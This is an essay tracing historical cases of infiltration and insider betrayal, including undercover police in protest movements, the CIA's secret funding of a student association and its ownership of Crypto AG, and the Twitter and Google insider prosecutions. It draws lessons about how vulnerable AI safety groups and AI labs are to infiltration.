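Mark Kennedy, an undercover police officer, joined the environmental movement in Nottingham in 2003 as Mark Stone, a climber with money and a van. He stayed for about seven years and took part in protests in several countries. In 2010 his girlfriend found a passport in his real name while they were on holiday. She and other friends searched public records and found evidence that he was a policeman. They confronted him that October, and he admitted it. Early in 2011 the trial of six activists accused of plotting to shut down a power station collapsed. The Court of Appeal later quashed 20 convictions over the same plan because prosecutors had withheld Kennedy's secret recordings.

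The people who exposed Kennedy knew him well enough to notice inconsistencies, and then they checked documents. They had no access to police files. His closeness to them had protected him for years, since few people investigate a partner or an old friend, but it also gave them the chance to find the passport. A colleague who sees someone only at work would have far less evidence.

The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015, after a review found that the squad had placed an officer close to the family of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whose murder the police had failed to investigate properly. The inquiry's first report, in June 2023, covers 1968 to 1982. Its chairman, Sir John Mitting, found that the squad's results did not justify its methods, and that the squad would soon have been closed if the public had known about those methods. He judged that only three of the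 groups it infiltrated in that period had been legitimate targets. The inquiry has since heard evidence on later officers, including Lambert.

### Easy entry and the cost of suspicion

Political groups were easy to infiltrate, largely regardless of the infiltrators' skill. The groups wanted members, so they let strangers in, and most had no way to check a stranger's history. They also relied on volunteers for dull, time-consuming work, such as opening the mail, which one informant did for ten years. A person with a van, free evenings or a talent for accounts could soon become indispensable.

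The movements also took shared belief as a sign of good faith. Anyone can learn to express a belief, and an infiltrator who turns up every week for years looks more committed than most genuine members. A frontier lab differs from these movements in that it pays its staff and rejects most applicants. It is less clear that it differs in how it treats shared belief, since some people in AI safety know each other through movements and social circles where shared convictions matter a great deal.

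A group that tries to protect itself by distrusting everyone can cause the disruption that infiltrators want. A September 1970 FBI memorandum recommended interviewing people on the New Left because interviews would "enhance the paranoia" and persuade them that the bureau was everywhere. In 1968 an anonymous FBI letter caused trouble in the Young Socialist Alliance largely because members worried about which of their allies had written it.

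The bureau also framed loyal members as informants, a technique known as the "snitch jacket". William Albertson was a leading Communist Party official in New York and had been a member since the 1920s. In July 1964, according to *Who was William Albertson?*, a Dickinson College web page, the FBI planted a forged informant's report in a car he had lent to a fellow communist, and the party expelled him. *William Albertson*, an online encyclopedia entry, records that his widow settled with the government for $170,000 in 1989, 17 years after his death.

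Such a label could be fatal in a violent group. George Moore, who ran the FBI section that dealt with Black organisations, told the Church Committee that he was sure nobody in those groups had died because of it. Asked whether this was luck or planning, he said "it just happened that way".

The Albertson case shows how hard it can be to assess an accusation of spying. The document in the car looked like proof, and the party's leaders may have thought they were being careful. A real informant would have had good reason to support the expulsion. Groups that expel people on such evidence risk losing innocent members while keeping the informants. That is one reason to get independent confirmation, as Kennedy's friends did, before accusing anyone.

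### The argument over AI safety groups

Some people think the AI safety community takes this history too lightly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* makes this argument about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The post also urges people who forecast a gradual AI transition to consider intelligence agencies as well as companies and legislatures.

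The post mainly argues that outsiders see a biased sample of intelligence staff. They mostly meet people from the parts of an agency that staff often leave, which tend to be corrupt or badly run. Competent teams with valuable secrets keep their people and stay out of sight. Anyone who judges the whole agency by the staff they have met will therefore think it is more harmless than it is. The post adds that these agencies have specialised for generations in infiltrating organisations, probably including domestic ones.

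The danger the post describes does not require a clever plan. If American security officials suddenly decided that they wanted more gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, one of them might go after the most effective opponents of that research simply to impress a superior. If such an attack had a 10 per cent chance of destroying a community, the expected value of all that community's future work would fall by about 10 per cent, according to the post.

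One commenter asked why Western intelligence agencies would threaten effective altruism, since he saw it as a purified version of the Western elite's own ideology. He thought the agencies had failed to invest in the movement because they were inefficient and short-sighted, and proposed that committed utilitarians take jobs in national security. Another disputed a side claim that lie detectors may now work, pointing out that the cited paper did not support it. The post's author wrote in a reply to a reader that even a 3 per cent chance of the movement being destroyed was worth looking into.

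The post is right about biased samples. The FBI hid its burglaries from its own lawyers, which also shows that a security service can keep a large operation quiet for years. But the argument is hard to test, as the post concedes, because hidden competence and incompetence can be hard to tell apart from outside. The post also overstates how well agencies guard their own secrets. It claims their employees almost never accept foreign bribes, but Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both sold secrets to Moscow for years.

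The FBI was good at getting people into the SWP and keeping them there. It learned almost nothing useful, but it still did real damage. The SWP files suggest that an AI safety group could also be harmed by an infiltration that served no sensible purpose, a possibility the post mentions only briefly.

The post names no infiltrator, and there is no publicly documented case of an intelligence officer, undercover police officer or agent inside an AI safety organisation or AI protest group. The SWP's record shows that the lack of known cases proves little. Protest groups would be the easier target. They recruit openly, and members of one, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, which gives the police an ordinary reason to take an interest in their plans. Rules that did not exist in the 1960s now limit American agencies' secret participation in domestic organisations,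 but do not ban it.

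## Two organisations that hid their ties to the CIA

The FBI and the London police infiltrated groups whose leaders would have thrown the infiltrators out. The CIA has also worked through organisations in which at least some leaders knew about the arrangement and hid it from everyone else. From the early 1950s until 1967, it secretly paid for the foreign work of the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments. In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Nearly all of the association's members and Crypto's employees were who they said they were, and did not know they were helping intelligence agencies.

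### Money through foundations

Campus leaders founded the association in 1947. It represented American students at international meetings, where Soviet-backed youth organisations were competing for the same audience. The CIA wanted the American representatives there to seem independent, and open government funding would have made them seem less so.

So the CIA passed its money through charitable foundations. Some existed only on paper, and others were real charities whose trustees had agreed to help. The foundation then made a grant to the association, sometimes through another foundation, and the association's books showed a gift from a private donor. *Spying on Students* (Rohde, 2015), a review of Karen Paget's history *Patriotic Betrayal*, describes 17 years of such payments, which covered salaries, travel and other costs.

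Avrea Ingram, the association's vice-president for international affairs, nearly revealed its CIA ties at the start. According to a passage from the book reproduced in The Page 99 Test's *Karen M. Paget's "Patriotic Betrayal"* (2015), in autumn 1951 he told an adviser that he had all the money he needed for a Latin American programme, and he mentioned to a possible recruit a "new hush-hush agency in the government" that could finance the association. The arrangement nevertheless stayed secret for another 15 years.

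In most years the CIA told the association's president, its vice-president for international affairs and a few of the staff about the tie. It called these people "witting". Paget became witting in October 1965 because of her husband's position in the association. An article from the University of Colorado (2015) describes how she was driven at night to a CIA safe house in Washington, where she signed a security oath before learning what the secret was. Breaking the oath carried a 20-year prison term.

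A student who signed before hearing the secret could not judge whether it deserved keeping. Anyone who disliked what they heard could not warn the other members without risking prison. The threat kept Paget and her husband silent even after the story was in print, according to the Hudson Institute's *War of Words*.

In return, according to The American Prospect, the CIA got information about the foreigners the students met and a counterweight to communist influence. Student leaders often go into politics, so notes on who they were and what they believed could stay useful for years. The agency also paid for young Americans to attend the Soviet-run World Youth Festivals and argue against the Soviet position. One of them, the future feminist leader Gloria Steinem, knew where the money came from and later said she would do it again.

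The CIA did not have to give many orders. The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy?* describes a group of former association leaders who had moved on to foundations, youth organisations or the CIA itself and kept the association within the broad limits of American interests. A student who knew of the CIA's role and already opposed Soviet communism could feel that the agency was paying for work he would have done anyway.

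### Michael Wood and Ramparts

Michael Wood raised money for the association and could not understand why its president, Philip Sherburne, kept him away from its largest donors. In 1966 Sherburne told him that those donors were passing on money from the CIA. The secrecy oath bound only people who had signed it, and Wood had not. After some months he took the story to Ramparts, a left-wing magazine in San Francisco.

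Ramparts found other evidence to support his account. In 1964 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, had said at a public hearing that the CIA was passing money through a New York charity, the J. M. Kaplan Fund. He named eight obscure foundations that had given to the fund, but then stopped pursuing the matter. The magazine's researchers went through foundations' tax filings and connected some of the association's donors to foundations Patman had named. In February 1967 Ramparts announced its findings in newspaper advertisements, and the association's leaders confirmed the relationship with the CIA.

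President Johnson appointed a committee on 15 February (Johnson, 1967, *Statement by the President Concerning the Report*). Nicholas Katzenbach, by then Under Secretary of State, chaired it, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was one of the other two members. It reported six weeks later. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*, a covering note by one of Johnson's aides, accompanies the committee's report. The committee recommended that no federal agency covertly fund the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations, directly or indirectly, and that the government find a way to fund their overseas work openly. Johnson ordered the ban at once and promised to consider the open funding.

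The committee thought secret funding had been necessary when it began but was now outdated, Time reported, and it did not condemn what the CIA had done. Helms signed the report but also wrote to the president that he was worried about announcing such a ban in public (*Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*). The 303 Committee, a secret group of senior officials that reviewed covert operations, was responsible for enforcing the ban. It told the CIA to submit every project that the ban might cover on the widest reading (*Memorandum From the Secretary of the 303 Committee (Jessup)*). Nobody outside the government could check whether the CIA had obeyed.

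The wording of the ban was also narrow. It dealt with money, so it did not mention recruiting an association's president as an agent or staying in informal contact with him. It protected American educational and voluntary bodies but not commercial companies, so it would not cover most of what a frontier lab does today.

The Daily Beast's *How the CIA Really Won Hearts and Minds* reports that after he retired, Helms named the Ramparts article and the Watergate break-in as the two most important causes of the Church Committee's investigation.

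### What the association's records would have shown

In the early 1960s, the best way for an outsider to test the association's independence would have been to look at its donors. Foundations filed tax returns that the public could read, and these would have shown that little-known foundations with no obvious source of wealth were paying year after year for students to travel abroad. After Patman's hearing, a patient reader could have used the same returns to link the association to the CIA more than two years before Ramparts did.

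Suspicion would have been reasonable even without that trail. The Church Committee later examined grants of over $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by 164 foundations, leaving out the three largest foundations. The CIA had contributed to at least 108 of the about 700 grants, and to nearly half of the grants for international activities. Nobody outside the agency knew that rate, though, and someone who had guessed it correctly in 1963 would have sounded paranoid.

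Staff histories would have been harder to interpret, because they would have shown former officers of the association working at the foundations that paid for it, which also happens in any small field where people know each other. Former officers who had joined the CIA would not have said so. The association's elections would have shown nothing wrong, because the members chose their leaders and the CIA then decided which of them to tell about its involvement. The association's foreign policy positions fitted CIA influence and sincere anti-communism equally well.

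Wood's discovery began with a fundraiser not being allowed to talk to the funders, which no outsider could see. Employees are well placed to notice this kind of oddity and need no technical skill to do so. But Wood learned the reason only because Sherburne chose to tell him.

### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

Johnson's ban did not apply to a foreign manufacturer. In 1969, two years after signing the Katzenbach report, Helms approved a plan to buy Crypto AG. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, is the fullest public account. It is based on leaked internal CIA and BND histories and interviews with former employees. People who were proud of the operation wrote the histories, which leave out awkward questions. However, neither government disputed that the documents were genuine, and Swiss investigators later found the CIA history authentic, though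 it contained mistakes about Switzerland.

The purchase completed a relationship that had begun informally. Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made his fortune selling cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. He was a close friend of William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. By 1960 the CIA was paying him a retainer of $70,000 a year, on top of $855,000 for renewing the promise. In 1967 Crypto launched its first fully electronic machine, with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. No single step in those 16 years was very large, and Hagelin already trusted the people he dealt with at each one.

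By the end of the 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA feared that he would die or sell the company. The CIA and the BND bought him out for about $5.75 million, split equally. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the buyers behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register has to name an owner. The BND history describes the law firm's annual fee as payment more for its silence than for its work.

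Very few people at Crypto had to know about the CIA. The company had more than 180 employees at the time and more than 250 by the mid-1970s. On the new board, only Sture Nyberg, who ran the business from day to day, knew. Later chief executives knew too, but Hagelin's own son did not, because the Americans thought him unpredictable. The two services held their own meetings in Munich, where they decided whom Crypto should hire, what it should build and where it should sell.

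A cipher machine of this kind mixes a message with a stream of characters that is supposed to look random. The NSA designed circuits whose output looked random but repeated itself soon enough for powerful computers to find the pattern, and Crypto sold machines with this weakness to its customers. The Venona codebreakers had exploited a similar repetition, which Soviet printers had introduced by accident. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes read in seconds what might otherwise have taken months.

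Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and weak ones for the rest. More than 120 countries used its equipment over the decades, and at times its machines had encrypted about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by never buying any, because they had a well-founded suspicion of the company's Western ties, though no proof.

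### The engineers who noticed

The employees who understood the machines were the most likely to find the secret. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, had long suspected that Crypto was working with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints and apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, dismissed Frutiger. This infuriated the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

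That same year, a former head of research and development at Crypto went to the Swiss federal police through contacts in the army. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken the machines it sold abroad. The Swiss Parliament's inquiry report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), does not name him, but the date and the story fit Frutiger.

The police took him seriously enough to ask the army's signals office for help. The office wanted to examine an exported machine but did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user manual's description. It then concentrated on the security of machines used in Switzerland and had no one to spare for the police's question.

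Wagner had hired Mengia Caflisch, a gifted electrical engineer. NSA officials objected that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". Soon she and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested one model and became convinced they could break its code by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. She also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared being unable to break it. The factory had put it into 50 machines before managers noticed. Crypto sold those 50 to banks and went back to the weak algorithm for the rest.

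As such episodes became harder to explain, Wagner told a few of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They assumed he meant German government restrictions and stopped pressing him. The answer was clever because it was true and gave people who already knew something was wrong a reason they could tolerate. Spoerndli spent 16 years at the company, and Caflisch stayed until 1995. She told Miller that you either had to leave or accept it in a certain way. Spoerndli had sometimes told himself that it might be better for the Americans to know what dictators were doing, which he now called a cheap excuse.

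The CIA and BND decided they needed someone inside Crypto whom the engineers would not dare to question. In 1979 they invited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Stockholm mathematics professor who had worked with Swedish intelligence, to what looked like a job interview in Munich. Two of the men there took him aside and told him that the agencies owned the company, and he agreed to help before leaving the room. Crypto's owners thus arranged the placement themselves, and the company hired Widman as its scientific adviser. Every six weeks he left for a secret meeting with American and German codebreakers and brought back designs for the engineers to build.

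The new designs had to pass the usual statistical tests, and any flaw that someone found had to look like an honest mistake. Widman's reputation also reassured customers. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War, he flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying.

Widman received secret payments. But most of the executives involved took only their salaries because they believed in the work, so a check of their bank accounts would have found nothing unusual.

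### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, on suspicion of spying. He did not know that the machines were rigged. Iran released him after nine months in return for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Crypto fired him a few months after he came home.

Bühler had begun to suspect that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, and he said so to Swiss journalists. In 1994 he and Frutiger appeared in a television report, which concealed Frutiger's identity. Michael Grupe, Crypto's chief executive, went on air and denied charges he knew were true. According to the CIA history, his performance may have saved the operation.

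The federal police had started a new investigation. Between March and November 1994 they questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced Crypto's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed the case in May 1995 without learning who owned the company. Two years later they sent Crypto, at its request, a letter summarising the investigation.

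An agency that discovers foreign spying may prefer to share in it rather than expose it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto, but it told the police that it had no sign of any foreign service behind the company. Only the service's head and one or two of his staff knew about the ownership. They wanted to read messages from the weak machines themselves, and their successors later did so with American consent.

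In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's dealings with Crypto. It reported that NSA officials had visited the company in the 1970s posing as consultants, but gave their real names, which an employee wrote down. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during these years. Iran, which had imprisoned the salesman, resumed buying almost immediately.

The publicity frightened the BND, which had already sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA carried on alone until 2018, when the owners broke up the company and sold what was left. A single magazine article had exposed the student association's secret, partly because its leaders admitted the truth. Crypto's managers denied everything, and with no documents to contradict them, the operation lasted more than 20 years after the Bühler affair.

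### The leaked histories and the Swiss inquiry

In February 2020, the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published their findings from the leaked histories. The former research head had told the police essentially the same story 43 years earlier.

A Swiss parliamentary committee opened an inquiry within days and heard 32 current and former officials. Its best evidence came from intelligence files stored in a former wartime bunker. The current director of the intelligence service had not known about them during his first year in the job. The committee called it a stroke of luck that the files had survived, because the service had destroyed other papers from its dealings with foreign agencies between 2011 and 2014.

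The committee found that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did, because the Swiss intelligence service and the Americans had acted by mutual agreement. It considered the cooperation legal but thought it wrong that no defence minister had known of it before 2019. In 2017, one director of the service had refused to accept a written note on the subject. The governments that had bought the machines said very little, and Swissinfo suggested that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

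Miller reports, citing former intelligence officials, that the CIA secretly acquired another encryption firm besides Crypto and propped up a third. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a post on the website Electrospaces, reports that SRF identified another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, as the seller of weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS. Switzerland had itself profited from Crypto's rigged devices.

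### What an outsider could have checked at Crypto

Anyone who tried to find out who owned Crypto would have traced it to Liechtenstein and got no further. The police got no further either, though they could summon directors for questioning. The refusal to name the owners was some reason for suspicion, because a company that asks governments to trust it with their secrets has an unusually strong reason to say who owns it, although many honest businesses also keep their owners secret.

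Crypto was a private company, so outsiders could not see its accounts. In the 1970s they would have shown a thriving business with real customers. But by the mid-1990s Crypto would have gone bankrupt without money from the US government, and someone who saw the accounts might have asked why anonymous shareholders kept funding a failing firm.

Personal histories held more clues. Friedman's papers, which went to the Virginia Military Institute after he died in 1969, included years of correspondence with Hagelin and references to a "Boris project". Researchers who read them in the 1970s could have learned that Crypto's founder had a secret understanding with American codebreakers, though not that the CIA by then owned the company. Widman's work with Swedish intelligence would also have raised questions, but many legitimate cipher experts have worked for a government.

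Testing the machines offered the best chance of discovering the weaknesses, since Caflisch and Spoerndli had found serious ones using the skills and equipment they had. But testers needed a weakened machine, and Switzerland always received secure ones, so its experts could examine their own purchases for years and correctly find nothing wrong. Evaluators would face the same problem if an AI company gave them a different model from the one it gave its customers. After Widman arrived, the usual tests were no longer enough even when the tester had a weakened machine.

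Many customers seem to have relied on one another to test the products. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought Crypto's international business in 2018 without learning who was selling it. He had heard the old allegations and dismissed them as "just rumors", partly because foreign governments were still customers and he assumed they had tested the products thoroughly.

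## Employees who passed company secrets: Twitter and Google

The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, so it could decide what the company built and sold. A government with no stake in a company has to rely on people who work there. Two former employees of Californian technology companies have recently been tried on charges of serving a foreign state. One jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had worked at Twitter (now X), of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Another convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer also known as Leon Ding, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, but the judge later threw out the part of the verdict that concerned China. The Twitter case is much better evidence of how a state recruits someone who already works at a company, although Ding's case looks like the closer precedent for a lab because Google trains frontier models.

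### How the Saudis approached Twitter's staff

Twitter hired Abouammo, an American citizen, in November 2013 to manage its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. He helped journalists, celebrities and other prominent people use the site and dealt with their complaints. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so getting on well with powerful Saudis was part of his job.

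Abouammo's first contacts with the Saudis were ordinary business. Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), an FBI agent's sworn account of the case, describes an April 2014 email in which a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a Saudi news personality's account. Twitter gave the task to Abouammo, who invited the firm to send him any other requests concerning the Saudi government. A month later a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors, who came in June, included Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who later became crown prince and the kingdom's de facto leader. On the day of the tour Binasaker asked Abouammo to get the prince's account verified, and soon sent him a photograph of the two of them together.

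They met again in London that December, when Abouammo was there for a Twitter event. Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (FindLaw). Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that had a large following and accused the royal family of corruption.

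Within a week of the meeting, Abouammo looked up the email address behind that account. He looked at the account's details at least six more times by the end of February 2015. Binasaker sent him a dossier on how the account's owner had supposedly broken Saudi law. That February, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. In March, Abouammo wrote to him that "we will delete evil my brother", and Binasaker replied with a thumbs-up.

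Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. He later told the FBI that one reason was "mounting pressure" from his contacts in the Saudi government. Binasaker sent him another $100,000 that July and $100,000 more in January 2016, bringing the total to $300,000. By then Abouammo was a freelance consultant in Seattle and still passed Saudi requests to his former colleagues.

Handling the early requests was part of a partnerships manager's job, and none of them involved private data. By the time Binasaker wanted something improper, he and the manager had known each other for six months. The relationship between Crypto's Boris Hagelin and the Americans also grew gradually, but over many more years.

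Abouammo introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States on a Saudi scholarship in 2005 and earned degrees in computer science. Alzabarah had worked at Twitter since August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, helping to keep the service running. Prosecutors allege that he started viewing accounts for the Saudis after he met Binasaker in May 2015, the month Abouammo left. CyberScoop reported that, according to the complaint, he viewed nearly 6,000 accounts. Alzabarah has not stood trial.

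### What the two men could see

Both employees could see the email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates of Twitter's users, as well as their IP addresses, which identify internet connections and can help to locate the people using them. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that how much an employee could view depended partly on their level of access. Abouammo, a partnerships manager, used an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which let him search for users by name. His documented look-ups cover only a few accounts, while the other employee, an engineer, looked up nearly 6,000. The difference suggests that an engineer was much more useful to the Saudis than a partnerships manager, although it may partly reflect how much each man was willing to do.

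Neither needed private user data for his work, and Twitter's rules forbade them to look at it without a reason. The company relied on its staff to obey. After December 2015, it began restricting such data to employees whose duties required it.

The information could be dangerous to the people it described. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained her brother, a Red Cross aid worker, because of his satirical Twitter account. They held him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and he has since disappeared. The appeals court did not say in its opinion how the authorities identified him, so his arrest cannot be traced to a particular look-up.

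AI companies hold similar information about their users, as well as their conversations with chatbots. A government that wants to find its critics might therefore value an employee who can read user records more than one who can copy a model. Such an employee could be fairly junior and know nothing about machine learning.

### The warning and Alzabarah's escape

Twitter had recorded which employees viewed which accounts, and prosecutors later relied on those records. But the company seems to have acted only when someone warned it, in late 2015, that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. By then Alzabarah had allegedly been viewing accounts for about six months, and Abouammo had been gone from the company for about as long. The appeals court took its account of the warning from a New York Times article and did not say who gave the warning.

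Twitter's managers questioned Alzabarah in early December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, he then asked several people to help him flee, including Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi marketing executive accused of acting as a go-between. He left the country with his family the next day and resigned by email on the way. He soon found work at MiSK, the prince's personal foundation, where Binasaker was secretary general. Questioning a suspect alerts him, and a company has no power to keep him in the country.

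The public found out almost three years later, on 20 October 2018, when the New York Times published its article. The FBI knew the article would reveal its investigation, so it flew two agents to Seattle the night before. They found Abouammo in his driveway the next day, and he immediately asked whether they had come about the article. He told them he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to the Saudis. He described the watch as "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500, and said he had earned $100,000 from Binasaker as a consultant.

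When the agents asked for proof, he went upstairs to find an invoice and emailed them one about half an hour later. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited downstairs. In November 2019, prosecutors charged him along with Alzabarah and Almutairi, who were both believed to be in Saudi Arabia by then.

### Abouammo's trial and appeals

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an agent of a foreign government, conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

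The case against Abouammo had gaps. He admitted opening the @mujtahidd account but denied giving Binasaker any private information. The two had used WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, and investigators never recovered their messages. The trial judge accepted that no direct evidence showed Abouammo passing on what he had seen, but found "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence" that he had. The timing of the look-ups and payments supports that finding. Abouammo said the money was a consulting fee, which is hard to reconcile with the first $100,000 arriving while he still worked at Twitter, in a month when he was viewing the accounts.

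Abouammo's lawyers argued on appeal that Binasaker held no public office and that Abouammo therefore had not worked for a foreign official. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in December 2024. It found ample evidence that Abouammo had knowingly worked for the Saudi government through Binasaker, whatever Binasaker's title. The judges added that Binasaker's visa application for a 2015 royal visit to Camp David listed him as a "foreign official/employee" and the Royal Court as his employer.

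The court upheld all the convictions but cancelled the sentence and told the trial judge to set a new one. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a resentencing hearing in June 2025 but gives no result.

Abouammo then won in the Supreme Court on a narrow point. As Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains, the justices ruled unanimously in June 2026 that prosecutors should have brought the charge over the false invoice in Seattle, where he made it, not in northern California. The court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. The justices considered only where that charge belonged, not whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

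### What Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. He became a permanent resident two years later. He worked on the data centres where Google trains large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them.

Ding uploaded those documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied the contents into Apple's Notes app and turned the notes into PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' graphics chips, a network card for connecting machines, and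 the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could have helped a competitor build the machines to train a model, though they did not include a trained model.

The reported size of the theft depends on what is counted. A 2025 indictment alleged the theft of more than 1,000 files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, while prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages. The charges grouped the alleged trade secrets into seven categories.

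Ding pursued a second career in China while he was still working at Google. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. He flew to China that October and stayed until late March 2023, attending meetings with investors, and he owned 20 per cent of Rongshu's stock, Courthouse News reported. Later in 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems to train large models. In November he circulated a company document that said its staff knew Google's platform of ten thousand chips and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

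Ding did not tell Google about either company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes prosecutors as saying that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card several times to make him appear to be at the office. Google's door records would have shown him at work in California on those days.

He still worked at Google seven months after his last upload, which suggests that the company had not noticed the uploads for most of that time. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors later raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret.

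### Ding's defence and the judge's ruling

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that what he took did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, because many Google employees and contractors could read much of it, and that there was no evidence he had put it to commercial use. Neither argument required them to deny that he had copied the documents. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jurors that they were not there to decide whether he had been a bad employee, since "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. She said Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn the company's rules for its staff into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

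The jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The Justice Department said this was the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, had doubts about the espionage charges long before the verdict. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go to trial. A memo from Ding's company described marketing its services to public universities and city governments in China, and Chhabria thought that was enough to allege an intent to benefit the state.

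After the trial the judge concluded that prosecutors had not proved it. In June 2026 he refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial, and rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

The ruling depended largely on timing. Ding took the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors had to show what he knew or intended during those months. But their best evidence of an interest in the Chinese government came from autumn 2023, when he applied to a state-backed programme that offers funding to attract technical talent. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". There was no sign that any of his colleagues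 in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Chhabria was harsher about the theft. On 1 September he called the copying a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard sentencing range for the theft was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that he was appealing against the conviction and that the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business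 network.

### Three offences and what each must prove

Under the law on foreign agents, prosecutors must show that a person agreed to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official and did not notify the Attorney General first. The offence dates back to the Espionage Act of 1917, but a person can commit it without spying or stealing anything. Courts have described it as a catch-all for conduct on behalf of a foreign government.

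The legal meaning of "agent" is therefore wider than the usual one in intelligence work. Binasaker was a prince's aide who ran a foundation, and the appeals court did not describe him as an intelligence officer. Directions from the royal court were enough to meet the legal definition. Abouammo's conviction establishes that he worked for the Saudi government, but not whether any Saudi intelligence service was involved.

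Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A person can commit it without speaking to a foreign official. Someone who steals a chip design to offer it to a foreign government may be guilty even if that government never replies.
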